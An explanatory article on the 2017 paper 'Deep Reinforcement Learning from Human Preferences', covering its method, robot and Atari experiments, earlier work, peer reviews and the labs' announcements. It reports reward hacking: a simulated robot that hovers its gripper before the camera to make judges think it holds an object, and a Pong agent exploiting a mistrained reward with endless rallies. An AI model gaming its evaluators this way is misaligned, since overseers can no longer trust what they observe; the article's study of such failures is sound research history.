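The program requests comparisons less often as training goes on. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons come from random behaviour at the start. After *T* frames, the rate of further requests is proportional to 2,000,000 / (*T* + 2,000,000), so it halves by 2 million frames and falls to a quarter of its starting value by 6 million. For Atari, the program collects 500 comparisons at the start, and the rate then falls more gradually, halving by 5 million frames.

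The researchers need enough human answers early in training, but they can't ask all their questions then. A policy that trains on a poor reward model at the start may learn bad habits that it never loses, so they also make 200 training passes over the first Atari answers before the agent begins to learn. They have to keep asking because a better policy reaches situations that the random one never did. Leike and colleagues explain that if feedback stops early, the reward model has to extrapolate to these situations and may overestimate their reward, which leads the agent to learn strange behaviour. To give recent answers enough weight, the Atari program trains the reward model on only the latest 3,000.

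### Training a policy while its reward changes

Once the reward model supplies the rewards, any RL algorithm could in principle train the policy. But the rewards keep changing as people judge more clips, so an action that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn a low one now. Christiano and colleagues wanted algorithms that could handle these changes, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with a learned reward.

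A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly. After a short stretch of play, it makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. It moves the policy's weights in the direction *A* ∇ log π(*a*|*o*), where π(*a*|*o*) is the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*, and *A*, the advantage, is the reward that followed minus the reward expected.

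The Atari agents learn with advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a second output of the network estimates the expected reward. Training runs 16 copies of the game at once and updates the policy every five steps. The robots learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy.

The best-known alternative for Atari was the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of every possible action and learns from a large memory of past play. When the reward changes, the estimates and any rewards stored in that memory go out of date. A2C learns only from very recent play, so it can adapt sooner. The paper does not state this contrast, but it is the likeliest reason for choosing A2C. DQN can also work with a learned reward, though. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN-based agent this way in nine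 games, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

Christiano and colleagues kept the standard settings for both algorithms, except that they increased TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. TRPO normally explores enough because its small updates stop the policy from settling too quickly on one way of acting. When the reward is changing, that may not be enough, since the policy can settle on behavior that the reward model later scores lower.

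### Removing hints about the task

To test whether an agent could learn a task from people's answers, the researchers had to make sure it wasn't learning the task from anything else. The end of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, is an easily overlooked clue. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for learning rewards and copying behaviour, an episode usually ends in success, as when a car reaches a mountain top, or in failure, as when a pole loses its balance.

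The comparisons do not fix the reward's zero point, so how the program normalises rewards can determine what the agent learns. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the episode ends when the pole falls, and the reward model has learned nothing. If the model gives +1 for every step, the agent collects more reward by keeping the pole up, so it learns to balance without any human help. If the model gives −1 instead, the agent learns to drop the pole as fast as it can.

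The researchers changed every task so that the end of an episode gave the agent no clue about how well it was doing. When a simulated robot falls over, the episode continues. The true reward includes a penalty for falling, but the agent never sees that reward, so it has to learn about the penalty from the human comparisons. Atari games still restart, but the agent gets no signal that it has lost a life or that the game is over, so it experiences one continuous game.

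They also covered the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle, since the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. They hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. For the robots, they removed the standard rewards' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because people cannot see torque in a video clip and so their preferences could not have reflected it.

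### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano had argued for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an undated Arbital essay from his blog on AI control. When he imagined rating a single action on a fixed scale, he found it very hard, because his impression of the action depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done.

He also argued that ratings must be both sensitive and consistent, and that these qualities conflict. Ratings must be sensitive because a system isn't rewarded for a small improvement that doesn't change its rating. They must be consistent because random variation between ratings would hide small improvements. Someone comparing two options only has to see which is better. Christiano expected this to help most early in training, when every output is bad and would get much the same low score. He suggested training a model to predict which of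 two outputs a person would prefer, then using that model to train the system, which is essentially the 2017 method.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. Comparisons also simplify what the network has to learn. The size of the rewards varies a lot in the robot tasks, so much of the training of a network that predicts exact totals goes into getting the scale right. A network that predicts comparisons needs only the difference between two clips' totals.

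People's preferences may be circular, with clip A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No reward function can reproduce that pattern, because it gives each clip a single total. If the three preferences are equally strong, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three clips the same total reward. Christiano discussed this problem in his essay, though the paper does not. He suggested treating the choice as a game between two players, each trying to produce the option that the person prefers, which doesn't require the preferences to line up in order. The 2017 method instead used a reward function, which can't represent circular preferences but works with ordinary RL algorithms.

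The contractors did not always judge by their own preferences. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the researchers told them to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break a tie. With a rule this precise, the contractors' answers mostly passed on a goal the researchers had already put into words. This was reasonable for a test, because it let the researchers check the result against a known reward. The backflip is closer to the intended use, since the person judging it could picture the movement but had no formula for it.

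### Clips instead of single frames

A single frame often shows too little to judge. For example, it does not show whether a robot in mid-air is jumping or falling, or which way the ball in Pong is moving.

Clips also make better use of people's time. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were seeing, so shortening the clips saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers looked for the shortest length at which this was true and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 for Atari.

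Comparing whole attempts at a task, as some earlier researchers had asked people to do, would have given people still more context. But each comparison would have taken much longer, and the reward model would have had to infer which of many more moments had led to the person's choice.

The two short clips in a pair almost never start from the same situation. One may begin with the agent about to win and the other with it nearly beaten, and a person might prefer the first just because the agent started in a better position. The researchers therefore told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, contractors were to treat its play as average, but if they saw it die, the clip was "definitely bad". For Atari, the researchers also asked contractors to play each game for five minutes first, since a newcomer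 can find it hard to understand a game from a clip of under two seconds.

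## What did the experiments show?

Christiano and his co-authors got agents to learn most of the tasks they tried from human comparisons, often nearly as well as from the real reward. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

The researchers ran two kinds of experiment. On standard benchmark tasks, they hid the true reward from the agent and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. New behaviours such as the backflip had no true reward, so the researchers described the goal in words and watched whether the agent achieved it.

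On the benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared human feedback with synthetic feedback, in which a program always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary RL, in which the agent receives the true reward at every step. They aimed only to come close to ordinary RL, because their agents had far less information.

Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, which fits the Atari figures. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play, and a person who compares 5,500 pairs of clips sees at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55 percent. Even for the backflip, the share was about 1 percent, since 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes out of 70 hours. The abstract on the conference website gives the share as about 0.1 percent, which looks too low.

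### Eight simulated robots

The robotics tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of them, the agent balances one or two pendulums on a cart. In Reacher, it guides an arm to a target. In the other five, it moves a body forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer.

For each task, the researchers trained one agent with 700 human comparisons, which is 35 to 58 minutes of work at three to five seconds per comparison. They also trained agents with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and trained other agents with ordinary RL.

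Christiano and colleagues report in the conference version that agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks. Training was less stable and results varied more than with the true reward, but average performance was similar. Depending on the task, a person had to answer between the same number of questions and about twice as many as a program giving synthetic feedback to bring the agent to the same level.

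The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from human feedback than from synthetic feedback. The researchers had told the contractors to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and only then at its speed. The task's reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The improvement probably came more from the instruction than from the contractors themselves, since the researchers could have written a stronger preference for standing into the synthetic feedback too.

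With synthetic feedback on 1,400 comparisons, agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. This was surprising because the synthetic feedback contains no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it gives the agent more guidance along the way. A reward model can learn to give credit for anything that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets a signal earlier. Some of OpenAI's videos of Atari agents fit this idea. The videos show the predicted approval as a bar beside the game, and OpenAI concluded that the agents had learned to value oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest and to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong.

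One of the paper's conference reviewers was not satisfied with this explanation and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The request was reasonable, because the agents may have differed in more than their reward. The researchers say they added an entropy bonus, a small reward for varied actions, when an agent learned from the reward model. In the conference version, they list this bonus and changes in the relative scale of the rewards as other possible causes. They did not run an experiment to separate the three explanations.

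The robotics tasks also had rewards that were easy to model. Their true rewards are linear or quadratic formulas based on positions, distances and velocities, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks alone. They used a neural network because they wanted the same system to work on goals without such formulas.

### Seven Atari games

The method worked less well on Atari games. The reward model had to work from the screen image, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game, almost eight times as many as for each robot task.

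The paper is inconsistent about the number of synthetic comparisons used in the Atari experiments. The sentence introducing the results gives 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots. But a few lines later Christiano and colleagues discuss results with 3,300, and they used 5,500 in their later tests of the system's components. The smaller numbers were almost certainly left over from the robotics section.

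Synthetic feedback worked best in BeamRider and Pong, where 3,300 comparisons were enough to match ordinary RL or come close. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary RL but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never matched it. They often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and in Breakout they reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

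In most games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons were comparable to about 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40 percent fewer. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues suggest possible reasons. People make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may judge differently. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so a burst of answers could all concern one narrow stage of the agent's learning. Better organisation of the work might fix the last two problems.

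Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies, and Christiano and colleagues think that short clips may be too confusing to judge. The synthetic results partly support this explanation. With correct answers from the program, the agent eventually came near the level of ordinary RL, so the reward model could learn the game from 1.7-second clips.

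Breakout is harder to assess. The paper reports substantial improvement with synthetic feedback but does not discuss the result with human feedback separately. Leike and colleagues name Breakout and Qbert as games in which the system "failed to work at all", though they may have meant the agent trained on human feedback. Even with synthetic feedback, Breakout was one of the two games in which the method never matched ordinary RL.

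In Enduro, the player drives a racing car and has to overtake others. An agent that begins by acting at random hardly ever passes another car, so the RL algorithm in these experiments had very little reward to learn from. The synthetic feedback had the same weakness, because the program rated two clips as equal if neither contained any reward. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car was making progress towards passing another, even if it had not passed yet. This gave the agent trained on their feedback intermediate steps to learn, and it outperformed the agent trained on the score.

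This result is the paper's best evidence that human judgment can add something to a game's own reward. Human feedback made up for poor exploration, but its advantage was over only one algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that DQN agents trained on the score did about as well.

### One run for each human result

Every human-feedback result on the benchmark tasks comes from a single training run. For synthetic feedback and ordinary RL, the researchers averaged five runs on each robot task and three on each game.

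This matters because deep RL can produce very different results when only the starting random numbers change. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the algorithms were "notoriously unstable", and that the spread in performance across ten such runs can be quite large. Luck may therefore have contributed to the failure in Qbert, the success in Enduro and the advantage on Ant. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the broader finding that human feedback was usually equal to synthetic feedback or slightly behind it across 15 tasks.

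The feedback was also collected inconsistently. Progress on Hopper was uneven because one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and one of the paper's authors made the comparisons for Reacher and Cheetah. The other six robotics tasks and the Atari games are better evidence that non-experts can train an agent, since the contractors for the robotics tasks were unfamiliar with both the tasks and the algorithm.

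### New behaviours

The researchers kept the same settings and trained three behaviours that the benchmarks do not reward. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright consistently and flip again after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Cheetah, which normally runs on two legs, learned to move forward on one after 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.

The third behaviour was to drive level with other cars in Enduro. The written instructions for this version were to choose clips in which the agent neither passed other cars nor let them pass, though an empty road was also acceptable. After roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background still confused it.

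These experiments are the closest to the method's purpose but also the least rigorous. The researchers made all the comparisons themselves, knowing how the reward model would use their answers. They presented the results as videos, with no ratings from independent judges and no count of failed attempts. The videos show that an expert could produce these behaviours in about an hour, but they don't show whether a contractor could have done the same or how often the training would succeed.

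Rahtz's reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind work provides some independent support for the driving result. Its driving agent also learned from human comparisons, while its Pong agent learned from synthetic ones.

OpenAI described another experiment, not included in the paper, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its gripper between the camera and the object, which misled the people judging it into thinking it was holding the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. But the reward model can learn only what looks right to the person watching, so they could fix the problem only because somebody had noticed it.

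### Removing parts of the system

To find out which components mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and trained new agents with synthetic feedback. They used 700 comparisons for each robot and 5,500 for each game, with small exceptions.

The researchers first replaced the rule that picks pairs on which the three reward models disagree with random selection, which worked better on some tasks. When they used a single reward model, they also had to pick pairs at random, since there was no disagreement to measure. That test therefore changed both the number of models and the selection rule, so the fair comparison is with the three-model system that picks at random.

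In one test, the researchers trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of learning from comparisons between clips. The total contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers had limited every Atari reward to between −1 and 1, which largely removed the problem of scale.

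In the robot tasks, the researchers also tried single frames instead of clips and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They plotted the results without the penalty on large network weights but did not discuss them.

All these tests used a program in place of people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues later examined that practice using crowdsourced comparisons for three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running). They found that synthetic answers were a good proxy for human ones only under some circumstances, but that agents could perform similarly even when the two sets of answers didn't closely agree. The component tests are therefore a reasonable guide to what helps a reward model learn, but a less certain one to what helps people teach it. For example, a rule for choosing clips might work well with a program but badly with people,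 who can find some clips confusing.

### The endless rally in Pong

In the remaining test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model got no feedback on the agent's later behaviour. Results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves over and over.

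A paddle that moves at random misses most balls and rarely gets one past the opponent. Comparisons from early in training can therefore teach the reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they offer few examples of winning a point. As the agent improves, it returns more balls and the rallies get longer, so the reward model must assign rewards to situations that were rare or absent in its training.

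Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are really bad at signalling when an input is unfamiliar, and still give confident answers. The agent then learns "really weird things" that score well only because the reward predictions are wrong. The RL algorithm is still working properly, since it is finding behaviour with a high predicted reward.

Christiano and colleagues say that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues stress instead that the model may predict too much reward for unfamiliar situations. Either error can lead to the same behaviour, because the agent responds to differences in reward. It will prefer to keep rallying whether the model undervalues scoring or overvalues the rally.

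The feedback in this test was synthetic, so every answer was correct according to the game's own rewards. The failure happened because the answers did not cover what the agent did later, not because the judges were careless or biased. A more careful person answering the same early questions would have left the same gap. Clark and Amodei had warned of this kind of failure in their post on the boat race.

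Feedback throughout training can correct this problem. Once the agent begins to rally endlessly, the person sees clips of the rallies and can choose a clip in which the agent scores instead. That choice changes the reward model, which then changes the policy. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be intertwined with RL rather than provided all at once.

That remedy requires someone to keep watching. Leike said he wanted to understand how much feedback an agent needs, whether people can give less of it over time, and how a system could identify when it needs more. Wiblin asked whether the system could detect that it was scoring unfamiliar behaviour. Leike thought anomaly detection might be worth trying, but the team had not tried it and he was unsure how well it would scale.

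### What a training run cost

In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost $25 for computing and $36 for human labour, or $61 in total. By comparison, paying one person the minimum wage to watch all 930 hours of play would cost about $6,700. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would now bring diminishing returns. Halving the human work, for instance, would save $18 and leave the computing bill unchanged. The conference version omits the cost estimate.

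The labour estimate is slightly low because it covers 5,000 comparisons, while the researchers used 5,500. At three to five seconds each, the full 5,500 would take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours and cost $33 to $55. The paper does not give the contractors' pay, and the estimate leaves out failed runs and the researchers' own time. Even so, human feedback had become cheap enough to use with deep RL in a simulator.

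Leike and colleagues wrote that people still had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. The Atari agents collected 930 hours of experience in about a day because a simulator can run faster than real time. A physical robot cannot, and would need 39 days of continuous operation to collect the same amount.

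## Was the work new, and how did the conference reviewers judge it?

The basic idea was not new. Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, including applications to a prosthetic limb and a dialogue system. They say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by a French group, published in 2012 and 2014.

### Ranking whole demonstrations

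The French group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, wanted to train swarms of small robots. A reward function for one robot in a swarm is hard to write because the goal is set for the whole swarm, and it is also hard for a person to demonstrate what one robot should do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier demonstrations. A program learned to predict the rankings, used its predictions to search for a better policy, and had the robot demonstrate that policy next.

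The program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar readings. It then scored each demonstration as

*J* = *w*₁μ₁ + *w*₂μ₂ + …,

where μ₁ is the fraction of the time that the robot spent in the first cluster and *w*₁ is that cluster's weight. The program looked for small weights that put each preferred demonstration at least 1 point ahead of the one it beat, with a penalty for every ranking that fell short of this margin.

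This is closer to the 2017 reward model than it looks. Since the μs are fractions of time, *J* is the average of a number assigned to each moment of the demonstration, much as a clip's total in the 2017 method is a sum of predicted rewards. Christiano and his co-authors replaced the table of clusters with a neural network, and their agents learned from the predicted reward at each step. Akrour's program instead made random changes to a policy, ran the resulting policies and kept the one with the best overall score, which included a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations.

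Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot searching a maze for a target and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements. They noted that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the dimension of the sensor readings. That was manageable for a robot with a few infrared sensors, but it would probably have ruled out learning from an Atari screen.

Experts have limited patience, so the group next tried to ask for fewer rankings. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considered every set of weights consistent with the rankings so far. A new candidate scores higher than the best demonstration under some of these weights and lower under the others. For each candidate, the program estimated the expected score of whichever of the two was better, then showed the expert the candidate with the highest estimate. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent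 policy in two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in a cancer treatment.

In some respects this earlier research was ahead of the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues cite *APRIL* for the principle they would ideally have used to choose their questions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also allowed for experts who make mistakes or lose interest in *Interactive Robot Education*, and tried their approach on a physical robot, the e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. All the 2017 experiments took place in simulators.

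The most important practical change in 2017 was showing people clips of one to two seconds instead of whole demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues estimate that whole demonstrations would have taken about ten times as much human time per answer. They used no fewer answers, with hundreds or thousands for each task, but their tasks were far harder than the hill or the maze.

### Short clips and live ratings

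Christiano and colleagues say their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who also used comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assumed that the reward measured how close the agent came to an unknown target policy with a simple, linear form. They also assumed that the program could start the agent from any reasonable situation it chose, and they did not test the method with real people.

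The second assumption fails in complex environments. If a program picks the position of every joint or object at random, it will almost never produce a situation that can arise in practice. The 2017 researchers therefore had to take clips from situations the agent reached, which makes a person's answer harder to interpret. Their results with contractors are evidence that people can still give useful answers, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had no such evidence.

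W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already learned a separate reward function from human feedback with TAMER, a system in which a person watches the agent act and rates what it does. In the 2017 method, people instead compare recorded clips of the agent's behaviour. Knox and Stone had applied TAMER to tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude more quickly than those in the 2017 work. Nobody could watch everything an Atari agent does in training, so recorded clips were nearly necessary.

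Christiano and colleagues distinguish their work from all this research by writing that "our key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". They add that their agents learned much more complex behaviours than before, and that they provide the first evidence that such techniques can be scaled up economically. They place the paper in a recent trend of using older methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning and imitation, with large neural networks.

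This description is modest and accurate. Two of the people who read drafts, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had co-written one of the ten earlier papers, so the work received informed criticism before peer review.

### The three reviews

According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Meeting Dates* (2017), the submission deadline was 19 May, about three weeks before the preference paper appeared online. The conference later published three anonymous reviews of the paper, without scores or an explanation of the decision.

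Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance, calling the problem important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, but noted that the paper had little theory and no guarantee that the method would work. The reviewer expected the paper to get a lot of attention, which it did. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed it 15th among the most influential papers from the 2017 conference. That ranking mostly reflects what other researchers later did with the idea, so it is poor evidence of how good the paper looked in 2017.

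The same reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge by value as well as reward. In RL, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on. The contractors' success with the driving game Enduro fits this suggestion well, because they favoured progress towards passing a car. The suggestion less obviously explains the good results with synthetic feedback, which ranked clips only by the reward within them.

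Reviewer 2's three-sentence review was dismissive. The reviewer considered the work a trivial extension of existing systems to problems of much higher dimension, "without any major difficulties". The review text contains no explicit recommendation.

The judgment is fair about the idea but underestimates how hard it was to make it work. Leike thought beforehand that the project would probably fall short in the time available. The team added several modifications after early experiments, and their Pong agent sometimes behaved strangely when the reward model got all its feedback at the start. Matthew Rahtz's reproduction later stalled for a couple of months over a scaling mistake. Most of the difficulty was in getting two networks to train together, which a reader who saw only the finished algorithm could easily miss.

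Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but "rather incremental". The reviewer hesitated mainly because the method differed too little from earlier preference-based RL, especially a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and colleagues. Using a neural network and moving to simulated robots and Atari did not seem to the reviewer to be enough of an algorithmic contribution. The reviewer also distrusted the result in which synthetic feedback beat the true reward, and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

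Reviewers 2 and 3 thus accepted the authors' account of what was new but valued it less. Their objection is strong if a conference exists to publish new algorithms. But nobody had known whether a few hours of human judgment could train a deep RL agent, and only an experiment could show whether it could. One could therefore argue, as Reviewer 1 seems to have believed, that the results were enough to justify publication.

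### A poster among 679 papers

The organisers accepted the paper. NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017) report 3,240 submissions that year and 679 acceptances, or 21 percent. Of the accepted papers, 40 had full talks, 112 had spotlights (short talks) and 527 had posters only. Papers with talks had posters too, but the conference listing for this paper mentions only a poster.

NIPS (2017) listed the paper in its programme as poster number 1 on the evening of Wednesday 6 December. The number was not a measure of merit, since the organisers seem to have grouped posters by subject. Number 124 in the same session was "Attention Is All You Need", in which researchers mostly at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

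The organisers reported that they accepted 29 percent of papers posted online before the decision and 15 percent of the rest. The rate was 35 percent for posted papers that reviewers had seen online. Both labs had publicised the preference paper in June, so its reviewers may well have known whose it was. The organisers said their figures had many possible explanations. Strong groups may post more often, for example, and two of this paper's three reviewers showed little deference.

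### What changed between versions

The submitted manuscript is not public, so the only way to infer the effect of peer review is to compare the conference version with the preprint on arXiv, an online archive. The preprint is an imperfect record of the 2017 text because the current file dates from 2023. Even so, it lacks a few passages that appear in the conference version and match the reviewers' questions.

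Reviewer 1 asked whether the compared clips came from different starting states or from a policy that acts partly at random. The conference version explains in a footnote that clips almost never start from the same state, and it says that they come from the agent's latest behaviour. Reviewer 3 rejected the explanation for the surprising synthetic results. The conference version adds a sentence with two other possible causes, but no new experiment. The main text also does not include the comparison between learned and true rewards that Reviewer 1 was curious about. Peer review seems to have made the paper slightly clearer without changing its method or findings.

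The authors also made cuts, probably because the conference allowed only nine pages of content. They dropped the estimate of what a training run cost, the comparison with chess ratings and several possible reasons why human feedback did worse than synthetic feedback. They removed the pictures of the backflip but left in the reference to them, which now points to a chart of Atari results.

The abstract exists in three versions. In the preprint and the conference paper, the share of the agent's interactions that received human feedback is given as less than 1 percent. On the proceedings website it is about 0.1 percent, and an extra sentence discusses separating the goal from the behaviour. The website text may be an earlier draft entered at submission. The smaller figure agrees with the claim in the paper's conclusion that a learned reward model cuts the interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders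 of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000. But 0.1 percent is too low for the Atari experiments, so "less than 1 percent" is the safer figure to quote.

### Accepted as reinforcement learning

No reviewer mentions safety or alignment. Reviewer 1 says the important problem is RL "in scenarios in which the reward function is unclear", a practical difficulty for anyone who builds robots. None of the five keywords in the conference listing (robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning) concerns safety.

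"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states its motive openly but briefly. The introduction mentions concerns about misalignment, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among other works, and ends with the hope that powerful RL systems will serve complex human values. The word "safety" does not occur in the main text, but readers who cared about the subject could still see the connection. Jessica Yung, who presented the paper at the University of Cambridge that November, warned in her seminar announcement that slightly wrong goal functions could lead to dangerous behaviour, and suggested that algorithms might one day learn moral values in the same way.

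The paper's acceptance shows that safety researchers could turn one of their problems into experiments that met the field's ordinary standards. This gave some credibility to a subject that many researchers had considered speculative. But it does not show that the reviewers thought safety was important, because they could accept the paper without having any opinion about safety.

Papers that depended more on a safety motive are a better test, and the same poster session included some. "Inverse Reward Design", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. "Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning", by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, is about letting people interrupt agents without the agents learning to avoid interruption. The main track was evidently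 open to such questions in 2017. It is harder to tell how common such papers were, and counting titles would not settle it, because "safe" can mean something else. In "Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games", one of the year's three best papers, a "safe" strategy is one that gives an opponent no new weakness to exploit.

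## How did each lab present the result?

The labs published separate announcements, DeepMind on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI on 13 June. Leike, Martic and Legg signed DeepMind's. Amodei and Christiano signed OpenAI's with Alex Ray, who is not one of the paper's authors. Both announcements open with safety, a motive the paper mentions only briefly.

The two labs had probably seen each other's drafts. OpenAI warned that getting a complex goal "a bit wrong" can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". On DeepMind's page, Leike and colleagues wrote that getting it "even a bit wrong could lead to undesirable or even dangerous behaviour". The page also links to OpenAI's post, which has a later date, so either the labs had agreed when to publish or DeepMind added the link afterwards.

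DeepMind's announcement and the paper's abstract on the conference website also share the phrase about separating the goal from the behaviour and the figure of about 0.1 percent, neither of which is in the preprint's abstract. This supports the guess that the website preserves an early draft, and it may explain why DeepMind published a percentage that is too low.

### Two ways to introduce the same work

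Amodei, Christiano and Ray began with the research claim that one step towards safe AI systems is to remove the need for people to write goal functions, their term for reward functions. They said the danger came from using a simple stand-in for a complex goal. Their next sentence credited DeepMind's safety team, and they then turned to the algorithm.

Leike and colleagues took longer to reach the result, and did not describe the new method until the fourth paragraph. They started with the hope that AI would help with problems from climate change to healthcare, and said that developers must build it responsibly. They cited the Partnership on AI and DeepMind's safety team as evidence that the company took this seriously. They said they worked with OpenAI because safety research needs to be "open and collaborative" so that best practices spread as widely as possible.

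OpenAI gave no reason for the collaboration. It also addressed a narrower audience than DeepMind did, since Amodei, Christiano and Ray called the post representative of their safety team's work and asked interested readers to join. Neither lab explained its choices, but a plausible reading is that DeepMind had more need to reassure the public because it belonged to one of the world's largest companies, while OpenAI was small and short of researchers.

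Both labs said they would keep working together. OpenAI planned to collaborate "on topics that touch on long-term AI safety". DeepMind called the collaboration ongoing and the paper its first results, but did not mention the long term. Its concern was the use of machine learning on harder real-world problems. DeepMind's technical plans were more specific than OpenAI's. Both labs wanted to reduce the amount of feedback needed, and DeepMind also suggested letting people give it in ordinary language.

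Each lab named the other's researchers, but OpenAI did not name Brown, one of its own three authors on the paper. DeepMind listed him among the OpenAI contributors. OpenAI linked to four earlier works on learning from human feedback and claimed only to have scaled the approach up to much more complicated tasks. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues contrasted their system with "classic RL systems" and mentioned no earlier research on human feedback, so someone who read only that announcement could have thought the basic idea was new.

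### How accurate were the announcements?

In DeepMind's most misleading sentence, Leike and colleagues wrote that "as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert" is sometimes enough to train the system, including for new behaviours such as backflips. This combines two separate results. Christiano and colleagues used contractors for most of the standard tasks, and the quickest of these took about 30 minutes. They taught the backflip themselves, with 900 comparisons in just under an hour. To finish in 30 minutes, they would have had to make a comparison every two seconds, while contractors usually took three to five. The paper has no evidence on whether a non-expert could teach a robot to do a backflip.

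The paper's abstract makes it easy to assume, mistakenly, that non-experts trained the complex new behaviours. It describes the human preferences as "(non-expert)" and, a few lines later, mentions behaviours trained in about an hour, without saying who trained them. DeepMind also went further than the paper by describing the method as suitable for people "with no technical experience". Christiano and colleagues say only that the contractors for the robot tasks were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm.

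Both labs exaggerated how much the method reduces the need to specify a goal. Leike and colleagues said that it removes the need to specify a goal for the algorithm in advance. But the contractors worked from written instructions, some of which included rules for breaking ties. The method removes the need to turn the goal into code, though somebody still has to decide what the agent should do and, if other people are judging the clips, explain it to them.

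DeepMind may have been too harsh about Breakout. It described total failure on Breakout and Qbert, but this can only refer to the runs with human feedback, since the paper reports progress on both games with synthetic feedback. Neither lab's announcement mentions synthetic feedback.

OpenAI seems to contradict DeepMind on Breakout, but probably only because of a slip in naming the game. Describing a row of animations, Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote that the agents had learned to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong. However, the second animation's file name refers to Space Invaders, and no file in the row is named after Breakout. Even if they did mean Breakout, the claim would be weaker than it sounds, because the animations show a prediction of how much a person would approve of the agent's behaviour, and a system can predict approval well while playing badly.

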